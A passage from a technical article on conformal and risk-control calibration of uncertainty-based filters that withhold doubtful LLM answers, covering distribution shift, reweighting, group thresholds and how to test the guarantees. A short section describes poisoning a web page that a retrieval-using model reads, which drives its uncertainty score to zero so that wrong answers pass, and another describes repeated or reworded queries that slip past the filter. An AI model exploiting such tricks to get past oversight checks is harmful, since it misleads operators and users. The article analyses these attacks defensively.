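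### Users who adapt and users who attack

Users can shift the distribution by reacting to the filter. When the system withholds an answer, many people will ask again, and a score based on random samples may be lower the next time.

Suppose that of every 1,000 questions, 300 always pass and 4 percent of their answers are wrong. The other 700 each have a 10 percent chance of passing on any one attempt, and 30 percent of their answers are wrong. If everyone asks once, the filter accepts 370 answers on average, of which 33 are wrong, a selective risk of 8.9 percent. If users try up to five times, a borderline question passes with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. The filter accepts about 587 answers, of which 98 are wrong, and the risk rises to 16.7 percent. An operator could find the cause in the logs, where near-identical questions would follow withheld answers. The system can stop simple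 repeats by storing its first decision on each question, but reworded questions are harder to catch.

Statisticians use the term "feedback covariate shift" for a change that the deployed system itself causes. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) develops a method for this kind of change. It leaves *Learn then Test*, the framework COIN follows, out of its comparison because that framework requires i.i.d. data.

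Attackers can raise the error rate further by looking for questions that the model answers wrongly with low measured uncertainty. If the system reads web pages before answering, for example, an attacker could plant a false statement on one. All ten sampled answers may then repeat it, giving a semantic entropy of zero. If ordinary accepted answers have a risk of 5.6 percent and attackers contribute just 5 percent of accepted answers, all wrong, the total risk is 0.95 × 0.056 + 0.05 = 0.103, or 10.3 percent.

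A calibration set drawn from ordinary traffic can't cover a deliberate attack, because an attacker can choose questions after the operator has fixed the threshold. The operator can't detect the attack from the uncertainty scores either, because it works by making them low. Other signs are more likely to expose it, such as a burst of similar questions from a few accounts.

### Reweighting the calibration data

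If the operator knows how the mix has changed, the old calibration data can still be useful. Importance weighting multiplies each calibration answer by the ratio of its probability under the new source to its probability under the old one. In the example with two types, easy answers get a weight of 0.6/0.9, or 2/3, and hard ones 0.4/0.1, or 4. Suppose 1,000 accepted calibration answers include 36 errors among 900 easy ones and 20 among 100 hard ones. The weighted error rate is

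$$\frac{36 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} + 20 \cdot 4}{1000} = 0.104,$$

which is the new selective risk.

An upper bound is harder to get than an estimate. Each error now counts as 2/3 or 4 instead of 1, so the binomial distribution no longer applies. Hoeffding's inequality still applies, but its margin grows in proportion to the largest weight. Here the margin is four times the usual 0.039, which gives a bound of about 26 percent. The guarantee in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also requires bounded weights, and its error term grows in proportion to their maximum.

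If the weights are known, the operator can get a tighter bound by keeping all the hard answers and a random one in six of the easy ones. This leaves about 250 answers in the new 60/40 mix. They are i.i.d. draws from the new source, so the Clopper–Pearson bound applies again. With 26 errors in 250, the bound is about 14 percent, well below 26 percent, but the operator has discarded three quarters of the labels.

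The operator must estimate the weights, usually by comparing old and new questions without labels. Bai and Jin found that their selection methods controlled errors with estimated weights in three simulated shifts, including one with complicated interactions between variables. They created the shifts by randomly discarding data, so the new mix contained nothing missing from the old one. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) proves a weighted guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, but only under covariate shift, where the questions change but their relation to outcomes does not.

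A new prompt or model breaks that condition. If a type of question never appeared in calibration, its weight is infinite, so reweighting can't help. The method is therefore best suited to known changes in the proportions of question types that did appear.

### Screening out unusual questions

Another approach is to refuse questions that look unlike the calibration data. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SConU*, test each new question separately. COIN's lead author also led this work. If u is the new question's uncertainty score and u₁, …, u_N are the calibration scores, the test computes

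$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : u_i \ge u\}}{N+1}$$

and refuses the question if p is small, meaning that hardly any calibration question was as uncertain.

One experiment tested the screening with Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects. The system returned sets of candidate answers, and the goal was that at most 28 percent of sets would miss the right answer. Without screening, a system calibrated on psychology questions exceeded that limit in most of 13 other subjects, and its miss rate reached 83 percent in mathematics. Screening cut the mathematics rate to 15 percent. A stricter version of the test, which counts a calibration question only if its own answer set contained the right answer, kept the miss rate within the limit across subjects.

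This is a large improvement for answer sets, but the basic test adds almost nothing to COIN when both use the same uncertainty score. Suppose COIN accepts answers with the 400 lowest scores out of 1,000 calibration questions. For any new question it would accept, at least 600 calibration scores are higher, so p is about 0.6 or more. At a 5 percent level, the test rejects only questions with scores above about the 95th percentile, and COIN already withholds answers to all of those. A confidently wrong answer has a low score and a p-value near 1, so it passes both filters. Screening could help COIN if it measured something other than uncertainty, such as how far a question's wording or topic is from the calibration questions.

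A question can pass the test without coming from the calibration source, and the test can also indicate a problem where there is none. In one experiment using only health questions, Wang and colleagues measured an average miss rate of 10.2 percent for Qwen2-7B, against a limit of 10 percent. They attribute such excesses to outliers that violate exchangeability, but they had split the questions at random, which makes the two halves exchangeable. The excess is also smaller than the chance variation expected in an average over 100 splits.

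### Separate thresholds for groups

The overall risk is a weighted average of the risks for each question type, so it can't exceed the largest of them. If every type meets the limit separately, the total meets it for any mix of types. Setting a separate threshold for each type therefore protects against unpredicted changes in the mix. It also prevents a low overall error rate from hiding a high one on a subject such as drug doses.

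In the experiment with extra hard questions, Salem and colleagues also tried a separate threshold for each difficulty level. When they defined difficulty by another model's score, the share of trials over the limit fell from 31 to 2 percent for Qwen3-4B, from 36 to 2 percent for Llama, and from 39 to 7 percent for Gemma.

Their full method arranges groups in a tree, with all questions at the top, subjects below and difficulty levels within subjects. The system tests a new answer in its most specific group first, and if the answer fails, tries the next broader group. Broader groups therefore receive only the answers that narrower ones rejected, which tend to come from harder questions, so the method calibrates each broader group only on answers its subgroups rejected.

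Fewer trials exceed the limit, but retention drops sharply. On ARC Challenge with an unchanged mix, the share of trials over the limit fell from 11 percent to zero for Qwen3-4B, while retention fell from 85 to 48 percent. For Gemma, the share fell from 9 to 3 percent and retention from 29 to 8 percent. On the harder MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B and Gemma were wrong on more than 56 percent of questions, and the method accepted no answers from either model.

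Much of the improvement comes from answering fewer questions. Salem and colleagues compared the tree with a single threshold strict enough to give the same retention, using the difficulty group that exceeded the limit most often. The two did about equally well in five of six comparisons. For Gemma with extra hard questions, the worst group exceeded the limit in 5.4 percent of trials with the tree and 8.6 percent with the single threshold. Setting the single threshold required knowing the tree's retention in advance, so the tree's main practical advantage is that it finds a safe setting by itself.

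Their version of the tree also uses the same calibration data at every level, which weakens its guarantee. They prove a guarantee without this weakness for a variant that gives each level its own data, but that variant lowers retention on ARC Challenge by up to 5.5 percentage points.

Separate thresholds can protect only groups that the system can recognise when a question arrives. They don't correct for changes within a group, such as a new prompt. They can also leave some users with few answers, because a group on which the model is often wrong will get a strict threshold or no usable one.

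### Relabelling answers in use

Every remedy so far depends on some assumption about what has changed. Labelling a random sample of the answers users receive avoids that assumption, at least for the period the sample covers. The sample has to be random because relying on complaints would reveal only the errors users notice, and a confident, plausible error is easy to miss.

How many labels this takes depends on what the operator wants to know. Suppose the selective risk rises from 5.6 to 10.4 percent, as in the example with two types. If the operator knew the old rate exactly, about 180 labelled answers would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase at the 5 percent level. Showing that the new rate is above 10 percent would take roughly 36,000, so an operator who waits for proof that the limit is broken will wait far too long. It is safer to recompute the upper bound from fresh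 labels and stop relying on the threshold if the bound is no longer below α.

Small samples can also make calibration and real questions seem to differ when they don't. Luo and colleagues chose a confidence cut-off for a model answering medical exam questions, with a target of 75 percent accuracy. The accepted answers were 81.0 percent accurate on validation data but 72.2 percent accurate on test data. Fewer than 2 percent of the questions passed the cut-off, so these figures correspond to about 17 right answers out of 21 and 13 out of 18. A difference that size could easily be due to chance.

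Each repeated check adds to the chance of failure, just as searching many thresholds does, so an operator who tests monthly has to divide δ by twelve to keep the total for the year at 5 percent. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* develops bounds that avoid this correction. If the data source does not change, they hold at all sample sizes at once, so the operator can check as often as desired.

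Between rounds of labelling, the operator can monitor retention and the distribution of scores, since neither requires labels. In the example with two types, retention would have fallen from 50 to 33 percent, and in Salem and colleagues' prompt experiment it fell from 87 to 67 percent. A sudden change in either is a good reason to label a new sample early. Stable figures are weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because the error rate at a given score can rise without affecting them.

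When the source of questions has changed permanently, the operator needs a new calibration set, but it can be small. Salem and colleagues moved Llama-3.1-8B from MMLU-Pro to ARC Challenge and calibrated it on different numbers of labelled ARC questions. With 25 questions the filter accepted nothing, because even 25 correct answers are too few to pass at these settings. It accepted 28 percent of answers with 50 questions, 56 percent with 100, and 70 percent with 500, which is about the same as with a full calibration on ARC.

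Adding the old data to the new did not help. When 500 ARC questions were pooled with the MMLU-Pro set, retention was only 42 percent because the harder old questions kept the threshold strict. Easier old questions would have made the threshold too loose. In both cases, the bound applies to the mixture rather than the new source, so it is better to leave out the old labels once there are enough new ones.

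## Testing whether the filter keeps its promise

Wang and colleagues tested COIN on random splits of benchmarks, which can show only whether the statistics work when the assumptions hold. Even for that, the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the published figures are averages over many calibrations, while the guarantee is about how often a calibration goes wrong.

### The experiments

The text experiments use 10,956 questions from CommonsenseQA and 2,000 from TriviaQA. Five open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters answer them: Llama-3.1-8B, Vicuna-13B and three sizes of Qwen2.5. Five vision-language models answer the 218 image questions in MMVet. The failure allowance δ is 0.05 throughout. In each trial, COIN calibrates on half the questions, and Wang and colleagues record the share of accepted test answers that are wrong. They repeat this for 100 random splits and plot the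 mean, with a band of one standard deviation on either side.

The mean error rate stayed below the limit on all three benchmarks, with both the Clopper–Pearson and the Hoeffding bound. Wang and colleagues found the same when they judged answers by two-way entailment, estimated option probabilities from sampled answers, or drew fewer samples. The results varied most on MMVet, where each test half has only 109 questions. If the filter accepts answers to 80 of them and the true error rate is 20 percent, chance alone gives the test error rate a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points.

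The table gives the mean test error rates for Qwen2.5-14B as the calibration set shrinks.

| Benchmark | Calibration questions | α = 0.15 | α = 0.17 | α = 0.19 | α = 0.21 | α = 0.23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 50% (5,478) | 0.1416 | 0.1607 | 0.1648 | 0.1648 | 0.1648 |
| CommonsenseQA | 30% (about 3,290) | 0.1394 | 0.1583 | 0.1648 | 0.1583 | 0.1583 |
| CommonsenseQA | 10% (about 1,100) | 0.1305 | 0.1496 | 0.1621 | 0.1643 | 0.1644 |
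| TriviaQA | 50% (1,000) | 0.1264 | 0.1473 | 0.1687 | 0.1859 | 0.1909 |
| TriviaQA | 30% (600) | 0.1192 | 0.1388 | 0.1589 | 0.1771 | 0.1871 |
| TriviaQA | 10% (200) | 0.1015 | 0.1285 | 0.1516 | 0.1608 | 0.1695 |

Wang and colleagues present the rows with 10 percent calibration data as a sign of robustness. The mean error is lower there because a smaller sample gives a wider margin, which forces a stricter threshold. At α = 0.15 on CommonsenseQA, calibrating on half the data gives about 5,000 accepted answers and a margin of roughly 0.8 percentage points, so the mean error should be near 0.142. Calibrating on 10 percent gives about 950 accepted answers and a margin of 1.8 points, so the mean should be near 0.132. The published means are 0.1416 and 0.1305, which is decent evidence that the code computes the bound correctly. The wider margin also lowers retention, which the table does not report.

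Two entries in the second row look like mistakes. At α = 0.19 the filter already accepts everything, so a higher limit can't bring the error rate back down to 0.1583. That number is also the entry for α = 0.17, so someone may have copied it into the wrong columns.

These results probably came from the full scan. *LEC*, a later paper by Wang and colleagues, gives pseudocode for a baseline that stands in for COIN, and the search in that pseudocode continues after a failure.

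### Limits that the model already meets

Qwen2.5-14B gets about 16.5 percent of the CommonsenseQA questions wrong, and the means in the first row stop rising at that level. A limit of 0.19 therefore requires no filter. With 5,478 calibration questions, the upper bound on the error rate with every answer accepted is about 0.173, so COIN accepts them all and reaches a power of 1. Wang and colleagues report this full power "at a risk level of just 0.19" as a strength of the method, but any sensible rule would also accept every answer with this much data.

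The model's overall error rate on CommonsenseQA is also below 0.17, so only the 0.15 limit, of the five in the table, requires the filter to withhold any answers. On TriviaQA the overall error rate is about 0.19, so the filter can meet the limits of 0.21 and 0.23 without withholding anything.

The *LEC* experiments include tests at stricter limits, on 10,000 CommonsenseQA questions with 500 random splits. With the Clopper–Pearson bound, Qwen2.5-14B kept 86 percent of its correct answers at a limit of 0.10 and 66 percent at 0.05. Vicuna-13B kept only 14 percent at 0.10, and Wang and colleagues report no usable threshold for it at 0.05. These results are much more informative about how many correct answers a filter discards than a power of 1 at a limit of 0.19.

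### Why a mean under the limit is not enough

If an operator uses no upper bound and picks the loosest threshold with an observed calibration error of at most 10 percent, the selective risk will average close to 10 percent but exceed that limit in about half of all calibrations. A small change to the rule could lower the average to 9.9 percent, and the risk would still exceed the limit almost as often.

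Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, measured how often a filter exceeds its error limit. They generated artificial right and wrong answers, using 200 for calibration and 5,000 for testing. With a 5 percent limit, the rule without a confidence bound exceeded it in 49 to 73 percent of trials, depending on the overall error rate.

The bands in COIN's plots give some indication of how often the test error rate exceeds the limit. If test error rates are roughly normally distributed and the top of the band just touches the limit, about 16 percent of trials lie above it. COIN doesn't report the number of trials above the limit, and even that number would need careful interpretation.

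### A valid filter often exceeds the limit on a test set

The promise concerns the selective risk R, and a test set gives only an estimate of it. Take one fixed threshold, with m accepted answers in the calibration set and another m in the test set. Let q be the observed error rate in calibration and q′ the one in the test. Both average R, and both have a standard deviation of about

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{m}}.$$

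The 95 percent upper bound is roughly q + 1.645σ, so the test error rate is above the bound when q′ − q is more than 1.645σ. The two samples are independent, which gives their difference a standard deviation of √2 σ. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

$$\Pr(q' > q + 1.645\,\sigma) \approx 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645}{\sqrt 2}\right) = 1 - \Phi(1.163) \approx 0.12.$$

Even when the bound is valid and fails only 5 percent of the time, the test error rate exceeds the bound about 12 percent of the time. The extra 7 points come from chance variation in the test set. Exact binomial counts give a slightly lower figure, roughly 10 percent for 400 accepted answers at a risk of 7 percent, because the Clopper–Pearson bound is slightly conservative.

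The calculation also holds for random halves of one benchmark, because each half varies less but the halves depend on each other, and these two effects cancel in the difference between the halves.

If there are m′ accepted test answers instead of m, the √2 becomes √(1 + m/m′), so the probability depends on the relative sizes of the two sets.

| Accepted test answers per accepted calibration answer | Chance that the test error rate exceeds a valid 95% bound |
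|---|---|
| 1/9 | 30% |
| 1 | 12% |
| 9 | 6% |
| Unlimited | 5% |

An operator who calibrated on 90 percent of the labelled data and tested on the rest would see the test error exceed the bound in nearly a third of trials, even if the filter were working correctly.

COIN picks a threshold whose upper bound on the error rate is just under α, so a test error above the bound is almost always above α too. For Qwen2.5-14B at α = 0.15, the mean test error is 0.1416. If the filter accepts about 5,000 answers in each half, that mean is about 1.2 standard deviations below α, and around 11 or 12 of the 100 trials should have ended above α. Wang and colleagues attribute such cases to finite samples, and this estimate supports their explanation.

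A test with 100 random splits can't confirm that the bound fails in at most 5 percent of calibrations. Using a 90 percent bound by mistake would double that allowance to 10 percent, but the share of trials above the limit would rise only from 12 to about 18 percent. Chance could easily hide that difference in 100 trials.

### Reading the power figures

The case for COIN over *Conformal Alignment*, its main competitor, depends on power, the share of correct answers that the filter accepts. On CommonsenseQA with Qwen2.5-14B and α = 0.15, Wang and colleagues report a power of 0.85 for COIN, 0.36 higher than for *Conformal Alignment*. On TriviaQA the advantage reaches 0.4 at α = 0.19. With Llama-3.1-8B, EigV as the uncertainty score and α = 0.11, they report a power of 0.56 for COIN, an advantage of 0.21.

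The COIN paper also reports that the filter generally has more power on CommonsenseQA with the Hoeffding bound than with Clopper–Pearson. For Vicuna-13B at α = 0.25, power is 0.92 with Hoeffding and 0.79 with Clopper–Pearson. If these figures are shares of answers accepted and both versions ran on the same data, they can't both be right. The Hoeffding bound is never lower than the Clopper–Pearson bound, so the Clopper–Pearson filter accepts at least as many correct answers in every trial.

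The likely explanation is an unusual scoring rule. *Conformal Alignment* defines power as the average share of correct answers selected. Wang and colleagues say they follow this definition, but they set the power of a trial to zero if its test error rate is above α. If v is the share of such trials and power varies little between trials, then

$$\text{reported power} \approx (1-v) \times \text{ordinary power}.$$

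For Clopper–Pearson, v should be about 12 percent. Hoeffding's wider margin lowers v to about 2 percent at error rates near 0.23, regardless of sample size. Conformal alignment limits only the average share of errors, so if it uses its full allowance, the share will exceed the limit in about half of its trials. Dividing the reported figures by 1 − v gives a rough estimate of the ordinary power.

| Model and limit | Method | Reported power | Expected v | Implied ordinary power |
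|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, α = 0.15 | COIN, Clopper–Pearson | 0.85 | 12% | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, α = 0.15 | Conformal alignment | 0.49 | 50% | 0.98 |
| Vicuna-13B, α = 0.25 | COIN, Hoeffding | 0.92 | 2% | 0.94 |
| Vicuna-13B, α = 0.25 | COIN, Clopper–Pearson | 0.79 | 12% | 0.90 |
| Vicuna-13B, α = 0.25 | Conformal alignment | 0.48 | 50% | 0.96 |

This is an inference from summary figures, because the paper doesn't include trial-by-trial results. If it is right, the methods accepted nearly the same share of correct answers in these two comparisons, and most of the reported gap to conformal alignment comes from the zeros. Conformal alignment probably didn't throw away half of the correct answers, though a reader who sees 0.85 against 0.49 will think it did. COIN still deserves some credit for exceeding the limit less often.

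The zeros can also produce the reversal between the two bounds. With zeroing, Hoeffding keeps about 98 percent of its ordinary power and Clopper–Pearson about 88 percent, so Hoeffding has the higher average whenever its ordinary power is more than about nine tenths of Clopper–Pearson's. This is common on a benchmark as large as CommonsenseQA, where the two bounds are close together. To explain the Vicuna figures, at least 13 of Clopper–Pearson's 100 trials would have to be zeroed, because each one lowers the average by at most 0.01. The expected number is 12, so 13 or a few more would not be surprising.

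The *LEC* results partly support this explanation. *LEC* reports both bounds for eight models on CommonsenseQA and TriviaQA, apparently without the zeroing rule, and Hoeffding never has higher power than Clopper–Pearson. For Qwen2.5-14B at α = 0.15, the Clopper–Pearson power is 0.96, close to the 0.97 in the table above. For Vicuna-13B at α = 0.25, however, Wang and colleagues report 0.79 with Clopper–Pearson and 0.76 with Hoeffding. The zeroing rule may explain the order of the bounds in COIN, but it can't explain why COIN reports 0.92 rather than 0.76 for Hoeffding, because setting trials to zero can only lower power. Either the Vicuna answers or scores differed between the two papers, or one of the numbers is wrong.

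The COIN figures don't justify choosing the Hoeffding bound. An operator who wants the test error to exceed the limit less often can lower δ and keep the exact bound.

### Simulating a source with known risk

A proper test needs the true selective risk at whatever threshold the method picks. Nobody knows that number for a real source of questions, but in a simulation the tester can choose it. For example, let the uncertainty score u be uniform between 0 and 1, and make an answer wrong with probability 0.4u. Then

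$$R(t) = \frac{1}{t}\int_0^t 0.4\,u\,du = 0.2\,t.$$

The overall error rate is 20 percent, and the selective risk stays within the 10 percent limit at every threshold up to 0.5. The tester draws 1,000 scores and labels, runs the calibration code on them and looks up the risk at the threshold it returns. If the threshold is 0.46, the selective risk is 9.2 percent, retention is 46 percent and power is about 52 percent. If it is 0.53, the risk is 10.6 percent, which exceeds the limit, so the calibration has failed. This test doesn't use a test set, so the problem with the 12 percent doesn't arise.

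Such runs take almost no computation because they don't use a language model, so the tester can do 10,000 of them. If 5 percent break the limit, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true failure rate is about 4.6 to 5.4 percent. With 5 failures in 100 runs, it would be 1.6 to 11.3 percent.

The guarantee covers every possible source, so testing one simulated source isn't enough. The source above is easy because its risk rises steadily. A harder one gives each answer a 0.101 probability of being wrong and a score unrelated to whether it is correct. A valid search then returns a threshold in at most 5 percent of runs, and a full scan should do so clearly more often. Other useful tests are a source with confident misconceptions and one with heavily rounded scores, which would show how the code handles ties.

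Running both bounds on the same simulated data can reveal programming errors. If the filter ever accepts more answers with the Hoeffding bound than with the Clopper–Pearson bound, the code has a bug.

### Using real answers as the source

Simulated scores may miss peculiarities of a real model. To capture them, the tester can treat a fixed collection of real answers as the whole population. The tester then knows the exact error rate at every threshold, and calibration questions drawn from the collection with replacement are i.i.d.

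In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) ran an audit of this kind on models that return a probability for each option the caller supplies. They made 190 comparisons with 2,000 to 10,000 calibration draws each, and judged each by a confidence interval for the share of draws that broke the promise. Thresholds chosen by observed accuracy alone failed in 147 comparisons, while *Learn then Test* with a fixed sequence failed in none.

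Brom and Weigang also tried a full scan like COIN's, with a slightly less cautious bound. On average it accepted more answers than *Learn then Test* in 128 of the 190 comparisons and fewer in none, but it has no guarantee of its own. They prove that if the full scan and the fixed-sequence search both use the exact bound, the full scan's failure probability is at most δ plus the probability that the two return different thresholds. This can happen only when some threshold passes after a stricter one has failed. A tester can estimate the probability of disagreement by running both searches on every draw. Disagreement in 1 percent of draws adds only about one percentage point to the limit on the failure probability, but disagreement in 30 percent makes that limit too loose to be useful, even though the true failure rate may still be low.

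A good result on a fixed collection may not hold for new questions. When Brom and Weigang tested the rules that use bounds on about 3,000 new items per language, the guarantee held in four of six cases and failed in two. *Learn then Test* was among the rules that failed.

### What to report

Failure rates mean little without retention, since a filter that withholds every answer never fails. Zhou and Wang report both. In their artificial source with a 30 percent overall error rate, a 20 percent limit and δ = 0.10, the rule without a bound accepted 83 percent of answers and exceeded the limit in 59 percent of trials. Clopper–Pearson accepted 48 percent and Hoeffding accepted none, and neither exceeded the limit in any of the 100 trials. Zero failures in 100 trials shows only, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below 3 percent. This result was also expected, because Zhou and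 Wang divided δ among all 200 candidate thresholds.

A test report should therefore include, for each limit:

- The share of calibrations whose true selective risk is above α, with a binomial confidence interval.
- The size of these violations, for example the average and the worst, since the guarantee doesn't limit it.
- Average retention and power over all calibrations, without setting any of them to zero because of a violation.
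- The share of calibrations that found no threshold, and the failure rate among the rest, which can be high even when the overall rate is low.

The error-rate limits tested should include several below the model's overall error rate, such as 0.05 and 0.10 for Qwen2.5-14B on CommonsenseQA. Limits of 0.19 and above would not test the filter in that case, because the model would meet them without filtering.

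A tester who also wants to measure the effect of a change in the questions should run the same code on random splits of the same data. Zhou and Wang did this with six artificial groups of inputs that differed in difficulty. With a 10 percent limit, Clopper–Pearson never exceeded the limit in 100 random splits, but exceeded it in 27 percent of trials when the test groups were absent from calibration. Without the random splits, a reader couldn't tell whether the change or a programming error had caused the failures.

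### Checking one calibrated filter

An operator who has calibrated only once can't measure how often calibration fails, but can check the resulting threshold on labelled answers from the same source that were not used in calibration. The threshold is already fixed, so the binomial bound applies without correcting for the search, even if the original search was a full scan.

Suppose the limit on the error rate is 10 percent and the operator labels 400 newly accepted answers. If 29 or fewer are wrong, the 95 percent upper bound is below the limit, and the operator can conclude that the filter keeps its promise. If 51 or more are wrong, the operator can conclude with the same confidence that the true error rate is above 10 percent. With 30 to 50 errors, the operator can't draw either conclusion at that confidence level.

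Good filters often fall in that middle range. If a filter's true risk is 8 percent, a test on 400 accepted answers confirms the filter only about a third of the time, so treating every unconfirmed filter as broken would discard many that work. A test on 2,000 accepted answers confirms the same filter about 93 percent of the time.

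## Other calibration methods and what they guarantee

COIN's guarantee covers the one threshold the operator deploys. Most alternatives limit an error rate averaged over many possible calibrations, and they accept more answers mainly because this guarantee is weaker. An operator whose filter withholds too many good answers may be willing to make that tradeoff.

### Conformal alignment: an average over a batch

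*Conformal Alignment*, the main baseline in COIN's experiments, tests each new answer against the hypothesis that it is wrong. Gui, Jin and Ren train a predictor of correctness on part of the labelled data and use its output to rank answers, but any uncertainty score can take its place. If the new answer has score u and there are n calibration answers, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{wrong calibration answers with score} \le u\}}{n+1}.$$

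If ten of 1,000 calibration answers are wrong and have uncertainty scores as low as the new answer's, p is 11/1001, or about 0.011. A small p-value means that wrong answers rarely have scores this low.

A batch of M new answers gives M p-values. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for testing many hypotheses at once, sorts them and finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most αk/M. The system then accepts the k answers with the smallest p-values. The p-values aren't independent, because they all use the same calibration set, but Jin and Candès showed in 2023 that a procedure of this kind still keeps the expected share of errors among accepted answers at or below α, assuming only exchangeability.

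In the earlier worked example, 56 of the 700 most certain calibration answers were wrong, and so were 84 of the other 300. Suppose a batch of 1,000 new answers has the same spread of scores, and α is 0.10. The 700th most certain new answer has a p-value of 57/1001, or 0.057, which is below its cut-off of 0.07. If the 84 errors are spread evenly among the other 300 calibration answers, the procedure accepts about 770 new answers. COIN's bound with a fixed sequence accepted 400 in the same example.

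The threshold depends on the new batch, so the system can't decide on any answer until it has scored all of them. This suits processing documents overnight better than live chat. An operator could treat each question as a batch of one, but the guarantee would then be very weak. With M = 1, the system accepts an answer whenever p ≤ α, which limits only the probability that an answer is both accepted and wrong. The error rate among accepted answers can be far above α.

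The average is also over calibration sets, so an operator who reuses one unlucky set for a hundred batches may get too many errors in nearly all of them.

### LEC: almost the same rule with a fixed threshold

LEC stands for linear expectation constraints. COIN's lead author developed it with other colleagues, and it appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It gives each answer a loss: 1 − α if the filter accepts it and it is wrong, −α if the filter accepts it and it is right, and 0 if the filter withholds it. If the filter accepts a share ρ of answers, the expected loss at a fixed threshold is

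$$\rho(t)\,\big(R(t) - \alpha\big),$$

which is zero or less exactly when the selective risk is within the limit. On the calibration set, Wang, Aniri and colleagues require the losses to add up to −1 or less. With w errors among m accepted answers, that means

$$w \le \alpha m - 1.$$

LEC checks every calibration score and picks the loosest threshold that satisfies this condition. With 700 accepted answers and α = 0.10, it allows 69 errors, so the threshold with 56 errors passes. The Clopper–Pearson test at δ = 0.05 allows only 56. With no errors, LEC needs ten accepted answers, compared with 29 under Clopper–Pearson. In the worked example, LEC accepts about 770 answers, the same number as conformal alignment. The numbers match because, when the batch is as large as the calibration set, conformal alignment's condition is practically w + 1 ≤ αk, where k counts accepted answers in the new batch.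 LEC counts accepted calibration answers instead, so the operator can fix the threshold in advance, but the proof for conformal alignment no longer applies.

LEC is designed to limit the expected number of accepted errors divided by the expected number of accepted answers. Both expectations are over calibrations and new questions, so calibrations that accept more answers count for more. Suppose half of all calibrations accept 60 percent of answers with a 12 percent error rate, and the other half accept 20 percent with a 4 percent error rate. The ratio is (0.072 + 0.008)/(0.6 + 0.2), or 10 percent, which meets a 10 percent limit even though half of the calibrations exceed it.

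In exchange, LEC keeps more correct answers. For Qwen2.5-3B on TriviaQA with a 10 percent limit, Wang, Aniri and colleagues report a power of 0.600 for LEC, 0.522 for the Clopper–Pearson bound and 0.388 for Hoeffding. The mean test error rate was 9.9 percent with LEC and 8.8 percent with Clopper–Pearson. The gain is smaller when the model's answers need little filtering. For Llama-3.1-70B at a 5 percent limit, both LEC and Clopper–Pearson had a power above 0.99.

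Wang, Aniri and colleagues describe the confidence-bound methods as "overly conservative", but most of the difference from LEC comes from the choice of δ. LEC is in effect COIN's full scan with a failure allowance of δ = 0.5. If αm is a whole number, where m is the number of accepted answers, a binomial count with mean αm also has median αm, so the Clopper–Pearson test at δ = 0.5 and LEC both allow exactly αm − 1 errors. Otherwise, they differ by at most one error. With 400 accepted answers and α = 0.10, the test allows 29 errors at δ = 0.05, 34 at δ = 0.20 and 39 at δ = 0.50, and LEC also allows 39.

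### An exact counterexample

In a later paper, Wang, Ye and colleagues, a group that included LEC's lead author, showed that even LEC's average guarantee doesn't always hold. Their counterexample uses independent draws, so it meets LEC's assumptions. The score is uniform between 0 and 1, and answers are wrong only if it lies between 0.1 and 0.2 or above 0.6. The limit on the error rate is 20 percent, and the calibration set has 25 answers.

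The selective risk is zero up to a threshold of 0.1 and rises to 50 percent at 0.2. It then falls as the filter accepts more correct answers, to 20 percent at 0.5 and 16.7 percent at 0.6, before rising again. Thresholds up to 0.125 and between 0.5 and 0.625 are safe.

In about 7 percent of calibration sets, no answer falls in the lower error band. Suppose one such set has three answers that score below 0.1, 12 between 0.2 and 0.6, and ten above 0.6. LEC accepts the first 15, which are all correct, and then two wrong answers that score above 0.6, because two errors are below the limit of 0.2 × 17 − 1 = 2.4. The threshold is then about 0.67, where the true risk is about 26 percent.

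Other calibration sets lead to stricter thresholds, and more than half lead LEC to withhold every answer. Wang, Ye and colleagues summed over all 3,276 ways the 25 answers can fall into the four bands, using exact fractions, and got an average error rate of 20.8 percent. LEC's formula, read literally, puts the threshold at the first calibration score that fails instead of the last one that passes, which raises the average to 25.0 percent.

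The excess of 0.8 percentage points matters because LEC's theorem rules out any excess, although few operators would worry about one this small on an artificial source with a tiny calibration set.

The mistake in the proof is the step that sets the new answer's expected loss equal to the average expected loss over the calibration answers and the new answer together. This equality holds for a threshold fixed in advance, since all the answers are exchangeable. But LEC chooses its threshold because the calibration losses there have a low sum, without using the new answer, so the new answer's expected loss can be higher than the average. The proof also assumes that the calibration losses always sum to −1 or less, but they sum to zero when no threshold passes.

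The argument in LEC's proof comes from conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction from missed answers to other losses. Conformal risk control requires a loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. This ensures that a threshold fitted to the calibration answers, with room for one worst-case extra answer, is at least as cautious as one fitted to all the answers, including the new one. Withholding a wrong answer lowers LEC's loss, but withholding a right one raises it, so the loss doesn't have this property. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) had already proved that without the property, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum.

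### How often LEC misses its target on benchmarks

Wang, Ye and colleagues also ran LEC on three benchmarks with four Qwen models and five error limits, using 100 random splits for each of the 60 combinations. The error rate pooled over all splits exceeded the limit in 21 combinations. This alone is weak evidence that the guarantee failed, because a method designed to bring the error rate close to the limit will often exceed it slightly by chance. The whole bootstrap interval was above the limit in only four combinations, all on TriviaQA. Random splits are exchangeable, so LEC's theorem should have covered these four too.

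In all but three settings, any excess was at most about 0.3 percentage points. Those three were all on TriviaQA at a 5 percent limit, with error rates of 6.3, 6.5 and 7.3 percent, and in each of them LEC accepted fewer than 9 percent of answers. At that limit, a run of 20 right answers is enough to pass, and searching through about 2,500 scores gives many chances to find such a run by luck. LEC is therefore least reliable when it accepts very few answers.

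### Correcting for an unstable threshold

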